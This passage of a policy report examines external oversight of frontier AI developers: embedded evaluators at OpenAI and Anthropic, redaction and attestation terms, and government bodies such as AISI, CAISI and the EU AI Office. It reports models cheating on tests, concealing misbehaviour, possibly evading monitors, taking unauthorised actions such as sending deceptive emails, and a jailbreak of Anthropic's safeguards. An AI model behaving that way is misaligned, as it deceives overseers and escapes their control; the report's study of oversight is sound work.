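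Before 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested models through an interface shortly before release, on the developer's terms. METR (2026) was unusually frank about those terms in its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It had signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text. They had informally agreed that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

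The same evaluation shows why METR wanted to see more. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in METR's tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software, and OpenAI shared incidents in which the model had concealed misbehaviour. METR found this partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse conduct too. If a later model misbehaved less, it might have improved, or it might have learned to evade the monitors. METR thought ordinary pre-release tests could not determine which had happened.

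Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, for example on whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recounts that in September, after details of the attack became public, leaders of frontier AI companies called for pacing AI development, with embedded evaluators as the first step. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control". On 12 September Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access" at OpenAI, and the company endorsed "editorial independence". A White House accord later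 that month also included independent evaluation but did not explain how it should work.

The evaluators published their own minimum conditions in a letter, also in September. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI. The evaluators want independent control of their findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation.

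The companies were less generous in negotiating the details than in their pledges. As recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

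Anthropic replied that this account did not fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before could choose their own methods and criteria, reach their own conclusions and decide what to publish. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides established a working relationship. OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said it redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

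Under Anthropic's rule for newcomers, a firm that hopes to become a trusted evaluator must first get the company to approve its reports. Its incentive to soften criticism is therefore strongest at the start, when it has little reputation to lose.

### What the agreements provide

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability. The table compares these agreements with an earlier pilot at OpenAI by METR and Redwood Research, and with Anthropic's arrangement with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty is to be Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, but in October the two companies were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would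 report.

| | METR and Redwood pilot | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire | Faculty (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Duration** | 21 July to 11 August 2026 | Four months | Unclear | Six weeks from early December | Unclear | Unclear |
| **Staff** | One from each organisation | Six | Unclear | A team that OpenAI must approve | Interpretability researchers; number unclear | Unclear |
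| **Systems seen** | Codebase, monitor settings, internal documents | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety documents | Models' internal activity, including during training | Unsettled in October |
| **Access to employees** | About a dozen interviews | Authorised employees only | Unclear | Approved researchers | Works with OpenAI's researchers | Unsettled in October |
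| **Funding** | Unclear | OpenAI provides computing; any fee unclear | Unclear | No payment; OpenAI provides computing, devices and workspace | Unclear | Unclear |
| **Redaction** | OpenAI may remove sensitive information; public summary only | OpenAI may request cuts to confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may remove confidential information | OpenAI may request cuts; no results on internal-only models | OpenAI may remove confidential information | Unsettled; Anthropic reserves approval of new firms' reports |
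| **Right to disclose redactions** | No | Yes, including their effect on the conclusions | Major ones, under OpenAI's stated practice | Yes, if they meaningfully affected the conclusions | Major ones, under OpenAI's stated practice | Unsettled in October |

The summer pilot gave its two assessors deep access but few rights to publish. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) describe how they examined the software that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, found several weaknesses, and wrote a 61-page report for the company. According to CNA, OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, they worked on company devices that never left the premises, and they agreed to publish only a broad summary. They also could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, though they expect future evaluations to be more transparent. Readers of the summary therefore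 can't tell whether it includes the most important finding.

Transluce's assessors see much less, but *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out most of the conditions before the work began. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, and it will publish its requests and OpenAI's decisions. It will also document its conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. The worst term is the ban on publishing any results about internal-only models. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, and the public has no other way to learn about it. OpenAI's board-level Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete findings.

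METR's November agreement covers misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities and can look for failures that OpenAI's tests missed. OpenAI acknowledges that this scope is narrower than the survey METR had proposed.

Goodfire's project is closer to research support than to outside oversight. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI describes its own researchers as the "primary audience" for Goodfire's findings, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it shouldn't count as a check on the company.

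### What employees tell an assessor

Talking with staff is one of the main advantages of working inside a company, but the evidence it produces is hard to publish. Under Apollo Research's agreement, which Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research can publish information from a discussion with an employee only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo Research may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

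Suppose an engineer at Alder tells an assessor that his team switched off the automated monitor for six weeks. Under this rule, she can't publish his remark. If she finds the gap in the monitor's logs, she can report it without Alder's confirmation. If the logs no longer exist, she has to ask Alder. If Alder declines, she can tell readers that it would not attest to a statement about the monitor, and that she therefore can't conclude that the monitor ran all the time.

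Such a rule makes sense because the engineer may have misremembered, and a remark over lunch is weak evidence for a public accusation. The company also has some incentive to confirm true statements, because a published refusal looks bad, and it looks worse the more specific the assessor can be. Readers learn almost nothing from "Alder declined one attestation", but they know where to look if the assessor can write "Alder declined to confirm that the monitor ran in March".

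The rule's main weakness is that a request for attestation shows managers what somebody has said, and they may guess who said it. An assessor could make guessing harder by submitting statements in batches that mix employees' remarks with facts she found in documents.

Other terms make candid conversations less likely. OpenAI selects the employees with whom Apollo Research may discuss confidential matters, although Apollo Research can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Formal conversations go on record. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that if an employee who isn't on the list approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. An employee who knows that a manager ignored a warning would be taking a risk by telling the assessors.

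Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired have criticised the arrangements. Mowshowitz writes that the company ostensibly dismissed them for inappropriately sharing information in an outside safety collaboration. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, employees who remain may be more careful about what they tell an assessor. In their letter, the evaluators ask for protection from retaliation. In an embedded evaluation, the people who answer the assessors' questions need that protection too.

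### Is this employee-like access?

The answer is no by Transluce's own account, which calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack, the messaging system where staff discuss their work. With that access, an assessor could find out that a team had argued about a test result before anyone wrote the official version. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI approves the members of some assessment teams and sets different terms for each organisation. Korbak calls Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wants to walk back quietly.

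OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said the company would share what it learns to help establish good practice. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

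The point about standards is only partly right. The industry has not agreed on any, but AEF-1 exists, the evaluators' letter lists minimum conditions, and Apollo Research published its principles nearly seven weeks before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI could have adopted any of these or explained why it didn't. The claim that access will deepen has better support. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with more models and information on how test results influence release decisions, though they have not finalised the details.

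"Employee-like" was also a poor choice of words, since an ordinary employee of a large company can't see everything either. METR, quoted in Mother Jones, has suggested a more exact standard, access to code and infrastructure like that of "an employee studying similar questions". By that measure, Apollo Research should have the same access as OpenAI's own researchers on scheming. It would also need to be able to ask OpenAI staff questions without permission, though it would not need payroll records.

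A more serious gap, which Mowshowitz points out, is that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The assessors study models, training, tests and monitoring. These all matter, but a developer could still break a promise in its framework without any of the assessors having been asked to check.

In early December a public dispute showed how hard it is for outsiders to judge such arrangements. Alex Meinke, Apollo Research's head of research, said that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). The agreement had listed four claims for Apollo Research to check:

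- training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers
- strong tests do not bring out such behaviour
- models have not attempted it during internal use
- people would be able to detect the reasoning behind it

Evidence from one stage of training can be relevant to the first claim for that model, but is of little help in assessing internal use. Nightingale's researchers think Apollo Research will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

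OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and that he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while talks were still open. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports Chen's account that the evaluators have access to the company's largest reinforcement learning run, its transcripts, the monitors and staff, and that Apollo Research can ask for more. Both statements can be true, because a large run is still one part of one model's training. Neither side has publicly named a request that OpenAI refused.

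A dated list of requests and answers, like the one Transluce will publish, would help settle the dispute by showing whether Apollo Research asked for records of internal use and whether OpenAI refused, replied slowly, or never received the request. Even without such a list, the dispute is some evidence of independence, because Apollo Research publicly criticised its host at the start of a four-month project. It could do this because the agreement lets it explain its conditions and limits.

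### Pressures on the assessor

An assessor needs the company's permission to do the next assessment. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers influenced how they drafted their report on the Hugging Face attack. The November agreements create similar pressure. Transluce's six weeks end in January, so it may be writing its first report while negotiating the terms of the second assessment. METR's broader review of OpenAI's monitors still depends on an agreement about scope.

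A longer contract would reduce that pressure. If it covered, say, the next three major models, the assessor could publish a harsh report on the first and still have access to the second. The company could end the contract early only for listed reasons, such as a leak, and both sides would have to announce that it had ended and why. Such a contract would also protect a bad assessor from dismissal, so it should require someone other than the company to review the assessor's work.

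Frontier developers want to hire the same people who can investigate their models. A researcher who hopes to join OpenAI next year may avoid making enemies there without deciding to soften a finding. The same can happen to whole organisations. According to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz relays, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. If Goodfire had been assessing OpenAI while the talks continued, readers would have had little reason to trust its conclusions.

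Cooling-off periods, which OpenAI's protocols include, can help with this, but their value to the public depends on which moves they restrict. A rule that keeps an assessor from joining the company she assessed protects her judgement. The company's secrets are the concern behind rules that keep her from working with a competitor, including the proposal to bar evaluators from working at two companies at once. That proposal could make assessors less independent. A small organisation that can serve only one developer depends heavily on that developer's goodwill, and its staff can't compare what they see with practice elsewhere. A developer worried about leaks could instead ask the organisation to assign different people to each company. A year without job offers is also hard on a young researcher, so the assessor's employer may have to pay more or offer longer contracts.

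Friendships and past collaborations are harder to regulate. AI safety is a small field, and assessors may have trained, worked or lived with the people they assess. They also share ideas with them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists earlier joint work with OpenAI, including stress tests of training methods meant to prevent scheming. That experience makes Apollo's staff unusually well qualified, but it also means they could be judging methods they helped to refine. In accounting, an auditor who reviews her own earlier advice has a recognised conflict of interest.

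Declaring these ties is a start, but readers can't do much with a list of names. It helps more to write down, before the work begins, which results would count against the company, so that nobody can change the standard later to favour a friend. Someone with no ties to the company should also review the evidence, preferably someone from outside AI safety, such as a fraud examiner or a nuclear inspector. They would miss technical points, but they would be less likely to assume that a likeable research team had a good reason for what it did.

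The company's power to approve individual assessors needs limits too. OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for security risks, confidentiality risks and conflicts of interest. Those are fair grounds, but a company could stretch them to exclude a known critic. If the company had to state its ground for each rejection and the assessor could publish the number of rejections, readers would at least know when a company had rejected half the team.

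Confidentiality can also change a report, even when the assessor is willing to be blunt. A contract seen by Reuters bars evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Someone with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. An assessor who expects an argument over a paragraph may leave it out of her draft, so there is no record of a redaction. The best protection is to send the unredacted findings to someone besides the company's managers, as Transluce will, because the assessor then has a reason to write everything down.

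### A workable way to redact a report

Most disagreements over redactions are easier to prevent than to settle, so the contract should list the only acceptable grounds for redaction before the work starts: trade secrets, details that would help an attacker, personal data, and information belonging to third parties. It should also protect some content from any redaction, including the overall conclusion, the scope, the access the assessor requested and didn't get, and a statement of how redactions affected the findings. Apollo Research's terms already rule out redactions made simply because a finding is unfavourable. But a company that dislikes a finding can usually point to some confidential detail in the evidence for it, so it should have to justify each redaction separately.

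The company would have ten working days to respond to a draft. For each cut it requests, it would mark the exact words, state the grounds and propose a replacement that keeps the meaning. Suppose the assessor at Alder writes that agents on a project called Cedar ran unmonitored from 3 March to 14 April because the monitor slowed training by 18%. Alder could fairly object to the project's name and the 18%, which might tell a rival something about its systems, but it could not remove the length of the unmonitored period. The published sentence would then say that agents on one research project ran without the monitor for six weeks because it slowed their work, with a visible mark where a trade secret had been.

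Some findings are dangerous to publish right away. An attacker, or an AI agent that reads the report, could exploit a flaw in a monitor before the company fixes it. Security researchers normally give a company a fixed period to fix a flaw before they publish it, and OpenAI's protocols also provide for disclosure periods. Ninety days would be reasonable for most software flaws. The assessor should still publish the report on time, and should state in it that they are withholding a security finding and when they will release it.

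If the two sides can't agree on a cut, someone else must decide. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also raise concerns with the committee directly. The committee can read everything, which an outsider would need time and clearance to do. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign focused on OpenAI's restructuring, explains that the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured a requirement that OpenAI's directors consider only the company's mission when they make safety and security decisions. This could help an assessor whose finding concerns safety. But the committee is part of the organisation that the report may embarrass, so it is better suited to settling misunderstandings than to making the final decision.

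A small panel named in the contract would be a better last resort. It could consist of a retired judge, a security specialist and a technical expert, none of whom has recently worked for either side. Both sides would have to agree on the members before the assessment, when neither knows who will benefit from a strict panel. The company would pay the panel's fees in advance, so that payment doesn't depend on the ruling. Members would read the disputed passages on the company's premises and rule within ten working days on whether a listed ground applies and whether milder wording would do.

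The report should come out on the agreed date even if the panel hasn't finished, with the disputed passages blacked out and marked as disputed. The assessor can restore them later if she wins. Otherwise, a company could delay the whole report by contesting a single line, and a three-month delay might push publication past the model's release. Publishing a disputed secret by default would be worse for the company, because the disclosure can't be undone.

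The procedure would cost little compared with the assessment, but the company would have to agree to sign it. A company could still refuse to show the assessor a document, which the redaction rules would not prevent. The same panel could rule on such refusals if the contract defines the scope clearly enough for it to judge what the assessor needs.

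## Can governments do the monitoring themselves?

Unlike hired assessors, governments can order a company to answer questions, check its claims against secret intelligence and take a model off the market. Public bodies in Britain, the United States and the European Union already examine frontier models, but each lacks something it would need to do the monitoring alone.

### The public bodies and their powers

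The British government set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023, and several countries have since formed similar bodies. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, describes an institute with roughly 100 employees and £360 million in government funding. Its researchers have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested, and recently got OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking tips in about six hours. But AISI has no regulatory power, and its researchers don't learn how developers train their models. Developers benefit from cooperating because AISI tells them about flaws they can fix.

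AISI publishes research and evaluations of some models, but it shares a lot of its work only with certain agencies and companies. Even the list of models it tests can be confidential. In January 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, answered a parliamentary question about whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI early access to their latest models. He said the government does not give "a running commentary" on testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

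The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also depends on developers' consent. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let it test models before and after release, but those agreements aren't legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have since agreed to submit models too, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*.

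CAISI has far less money than AISI. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts CAISI's funding for the 2026 fiscal year at about $15 million. At IFP's estimate of $350,000 a year for each technical employee, including overheads, that would pay for about 43 people and leave nothing for computing. The White House requested $27 million for 2027. IFP thinks CAISI needs $84 million to do everything the administration has assigned it.

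The EU's AI Office has the strongest powers. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers and demand access to their models. It can also ask for a model's source code, appoint outside experts to examine the model, and order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission planned for about 140 staff when it created the office in 2024, but many work on research policy and other parts of the AI Act.

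| | UK AISI | US CAISI | US security agencies | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Powers over developers** | None | None | None under the June 2026 order | Can demand documents and access, and impose fines |
| **Staff** | Roughly 100 | Unclear | Unclear | About 140 planned, for all its work |
| **Budget** | £360 million (period unclear) | About $15 million in 2026 | Unclear | Part of the Commission's budget |
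| **Access to models** | Voluntary | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary, for up to 30 days | Required by law |
| **What it publishes** | Research and some evaluations | Evaluations, until a reported order to stop in June 2026 | Neither its tests nor its review rules | Guidance; developers' reports stay confidential |
| **Can it stop a model?** | No | No | Not under the order, but the Commerce Department has used export controls | Yes, in the EU market |

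### The American review of 2026

President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security on 2 June. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the security agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they give it to other "trusted partners", whom they and the government choose together. The order expressly rules out a licensing requirement. It gives NIST's director only a consulting role and doesn't mention CAISI.

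The test covers only hacking, so a model could help someone make a biological weapon and still fall outside the review. Participation is also voluntary. An article in Just Security calls the government's benchmark a sturdy foundation but says the administration undermined it by not making the review binding. OpenAI itself asked for mandatory testing by CAISI. The Decoder points out that such a rule would favour large, well-funded companies.

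A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was restricting CAISI, which had reportedly been told to stop publishing its evaluations. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected in a letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He praised the NSA's expertise but asked the administration to let CAISI work alongside it and keep publishing where possible. He argued that outside researchers build on CAISI's findings and that CAISI, through its public tests, had warned American businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

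On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after researchers reportedly found a way around their safeguards. The order barred foreigners from accessing the models. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone (Mayer Brown, 2026). According to The Record, Anthropic said that the same technique worked on rival models that faced no such controls. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, CAISI tested it, and the models returned on 1 July.

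The government asked OpenAI, rather than ordering it, to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and OpenAI did so on 26 June. It released the model widely in July after the government agreed. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the review is now "voluntary" in name only. The centre is a left-leaning opponent of the administration, but Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also calls the review de facto licensing. They have a point, since a company that has just seen the government shut down a rival's products has good reason to treat a request as an order.

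On 4 August officials went through the finished framework with a few large companies. The officials did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) collects accounts of its contents. The framework reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said that neither condition was clearly defined. It appears to exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download, including the Chinese ones that worry US officials most. During a review, the developer would reportedly have to hold the model in a high-security environment and limit its own employees' access. If so, this would be one of the few American rules that restrict how developers use their models internally.

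In September more than two dozen organisations, led by ARI and the Center for Democracy and Technology, sent a letter asking the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Signatories included Americans for Prosperity on the right and Public Citizen on the left. They argued that secrecy would damage public trust, entrench the most powerful developers and leave open-source companies unsure of the rules, and that Congress should know them too.

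Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. On 30 October the government replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). One is a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". To withhold it, the government cited exemptions for classified information, material that other laws keep secret, and privileged internal discussions.

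A new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has since told developers that they must report security incidents, but it named no penalty for failing to do so (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the group. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, it started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, but discussed no new laws or rules (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). That period ends in mid-February 2027.

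### How much of a security review must be secret?

The government has good reasons to keep its test questions and results secret. The questions could show attackers which abilities officials aren't checking, and a developer could train a model on them, even by accident. The results may describe working attacks on software that nobody has fixed yet. Storing such material also makes federal systems a target, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out.

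A White House spokesperson said the government was not "going to broadcast" even unclassified material to everyone, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*. But the security argument for secrecy is much weaker for the rules of the procedure than for the tests. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable, and compares it with export controls on encryption and computers. For decades the government has published the thresholds for those controls, such as key lengths and processor speeds, while keeping its assessment methods classified.

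De Mooy wants the government to state which abilities trigger a review, how long a review can last, how it picks trusted partners and how a developer can appeal. The government would also publish how many models it reviewed and restricted each year. If a review passed its time limit, the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power to stop it.

Hacking ability is harder to define than the length of an encryption key, because test results depend partly on the tester's skill. The government could still describe the threshold in words, for example as the ability to break into a simulated corporate network without human help. An attacker would learn very little from that description, but Alder could use it to predict whether its model Birch would need a review.

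### Britain's loss of early access

AISI's experience in 2026 shows how easily a public body can lose voluntary access. In April it was the only government organisation outside the US to test Anthropic's first Mythos model, and it published findings six days after the model's announcement. That model was the first to finish AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

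AISI had not tested Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic released it on 1 September, and Anthropic didn't publicly explain why. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* recounts that Bloomberg reported that month that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until American authorities judged them secure. Narayan lobbied the administration to reverse the policy. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that it had, and he announced the agreement the next day. Asked how long it would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

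The gap lasted about six weeks, but AISI lost its best chance to improve that model's safeguards. In 2025 Anthropic had given government researchers several versions of its systems during development, along with early safeguards to attack, and changed its defences based on what they found. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* notes that later tests can still find problems, but only after launch.

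A University of Surrey paper recommends that countries negotiate access guarantees with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. This would at least involve the right party, because a government cut AISI off. But Britain and the US had already agreed in 2024 to develop safety tests together, and that agreement didn't prevent the dispute.

Britain could also make early testing a legal condition of selling a model in the country. That would give it more leverage over ordinary products, but it might not have helped with Mythos 5.1, which only selected American organisations could use. A government has little leverage over a foreign company's model that isn't for sale in its market, and the same limit applies to the EU.

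### What nine other industries suggest

Governments have faced the question of which audits to do themselves in many other industries. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine cases:

- the certification of airliners
- the authorisation of radio devices
- the approval of medical software
- audits of listed companies' annual reports
- the monitoring of risks in financial securities
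- cybersecurity at nuclear power plants
- cybersecurity in the power grid
- cybersecurity at government contractors
- audits of large online platforms in the EU

The researchers rated each industry on factors including how severe and uncertain its risks are, how hard it is to verify a company's claims, how sensitive the evidence is and how few companies dominate the market. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where these ratings were high, as in aviation and nuclear cybersecurity. Private auditors did most of the auditing for radio devices, which are numerous, less dangerous and easier to test.

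From these cases, Stein and colleagues derive three steps for choosing an auditor. A government first asks how critical the audit is. If the risks are serious or poorly understood and the evidence is sensitive, the government needs an independent auditor, either a public body or someone it appoints. It then asks who has the necessary staff, skills and access, or could build them efficiently. Private firms are better suited to a large volume of audits that involve little sensitive information. Finally, the government picks the type of auditor whose strengths match those needs.

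For AI, the researchers conclude that public bodies should take a direct part in testing for critical risks, especially when the work requires looking inside a model. Private auditors under public supervision could check how a company is managed, test most of its security and run standard question-and-answer tests.

By one estimate, public bodies may need hundreds of auditing staff in a jurisdiction the size of the US or the EU. This figure comes from scaling staff numbers in other industries to the size of the American generative AI market, then $25 billion. Investigating a single threat could take up to a dozen people. Many would have to be technical specialists, who make up over 70% of the auditing teams at the US Food and Drug Administration.

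The paper calls these estimates rough. Revenue is a poor guide to how many audits an industry needs, and AI companies have grown so much since 2024 that the same calculation would now give a much larger number. The paper also describes who does the auditing but doesn't measure how well they do it. Audits can fail even where public involvement is strong. In aviation, one of the paper's examples of such involvement, the US regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two crashes of the plane killed 346 people.

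A simple calculation gives a similar order of magnitude. Suppose six developers each release four major models a year, and a government assigns a dozen people to each of four threats for one month per model. Those 48 people could test 12 models a year, so testing all 24 would take 96 people. The government would need still more staff to design the tests, run the computers and investigate incidents. IFP's $84 million budget would pay for roughly 185 staff on its own cost assumptions. On this estimate, AISI is about large enough to do the testing if it did nothing else, and CAISI is far too small.

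### Where public bodies are strong and weak

The best argument for a public body is its power to compel companies to cooperate. The assessors embedded at OpenAI can complain if the company refuses them a record, but they can't make it hand the record over. Governments also have weapons experts and secret intelligence that private assessors lack.

Public bodies are supposed to answer to legislatures and courts, but a legislative committee can't question a decision it doesn't know about. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, told Fortune that AI oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". A civilian agency could still ask the NSA to run the classified tests, which would make use of the NSA's expertise without letting it decide what the public learns.

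Pay is a persistent weakness. AISI pays staff below its senior leaders at most £145,000 a year, and many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Some people will accept that for a few years, but they may leave just as they become most useful. Stein and colleagues suggest keeping a pool of accredited experts from universities and companies whom a government can call in when work surges. These experts can have conflicts of interest. Ian Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake when he joined AISI, but few part-time advisers would do the same.

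Political pressure is a bigger concern, because a government can punish a company as well as inspect it. The Trump administration was already fighting Anthropic in court when it imposed the export controls. The Center for American Progress concedes that the controls may have been legitimate, but worries that officials could use secret powers to reward friends. For example, they could give one political party early access to a model as a "trusted partner" and refuse the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, but no public rule forbids it. Such favouritism would be harder to hide if officials had to give written reasons for their decisions and those decisions could be challenged in court.

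Governments can also be slow. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect America's power grids and hospitals, still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release, IFP reports. Governments can act faster when they only have to stop something. A speaker in the House of Lords said Anthropic got less than 90 minutes to cut off foreign users, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If officials can shut a model down within hours but need months to build the expertise to judge it, they are likely to make some bad decisions.

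Expertise doesn't prevent every mistake either. During AISI's own tests in July, two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including sending deceptive emails. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off key safeguards. It disclosed the actions and is building new controls, but the case shows that public testers need someone to check their work too.

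### What an international body could add

The scientists who called for an incident registry in October also wanted an international body to oversee how developers contain dangerous models. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that shared risks require at least some international monitoring and information sharing, and that shutting out allied institutes weakens the evidence everyone relies on. It also calls such an arrangement a "non-starter" without the US and its companies. According to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, Britain wants to use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to promote a single set of global standards, but Trump has said he would resist attempts to rein in the technology.

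An international inspectorate would be hard to create soon. The usual template is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors work under agreements that states have accepted. They also track physical material that is scarce and hard to move unnoticed, whereas someone can copy an AI model's weights onto a few hard drives.

Shared testing is more realistic. Public institutes could agree on how to run and report the same tests, so that each could use the others' results and a developer could go through one thorough evaluation instead of ten hurried ones. According to AISI, it agreed with its Australian counterpart in May 2026 to collaborate on evaluation methods and share research findings. An international body could extend such agreements to countries that have no frontier developers and little chance of negotiating access alone. It could also pass urgent warnings between governments.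 If AISI found that a new model could break into a widely used banking system, a central bank in Kenya or Brazil would need to know before the model's release, even if its government had no agreement with the developer.

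## Should licensed private auditors do the monitoring?

Private auditors could supply the staff that public institutes lack, and governments would keep the legal powers, which auditors don't have. Many countries check company accounts this way. How well it works depends on who chooses the auditor, who pays it, and who can dismiss it for poor work. American politicians and companies gave several different answers to these questions in 2026.

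### A voluntary accord and a compulsory audit

The loosest arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA signed on 29 September. According to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), it calls for four layers of checks:

- internal controls on models during training and use
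- an internal team that tests those controls
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- a committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that problems get fixed

The board committee is a useful addition, because managers can ignore an auditor who reports only to them. But each company finds its own auditor, and the accord creates no legal duty, so a company could drop its auditor without breaking the law. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

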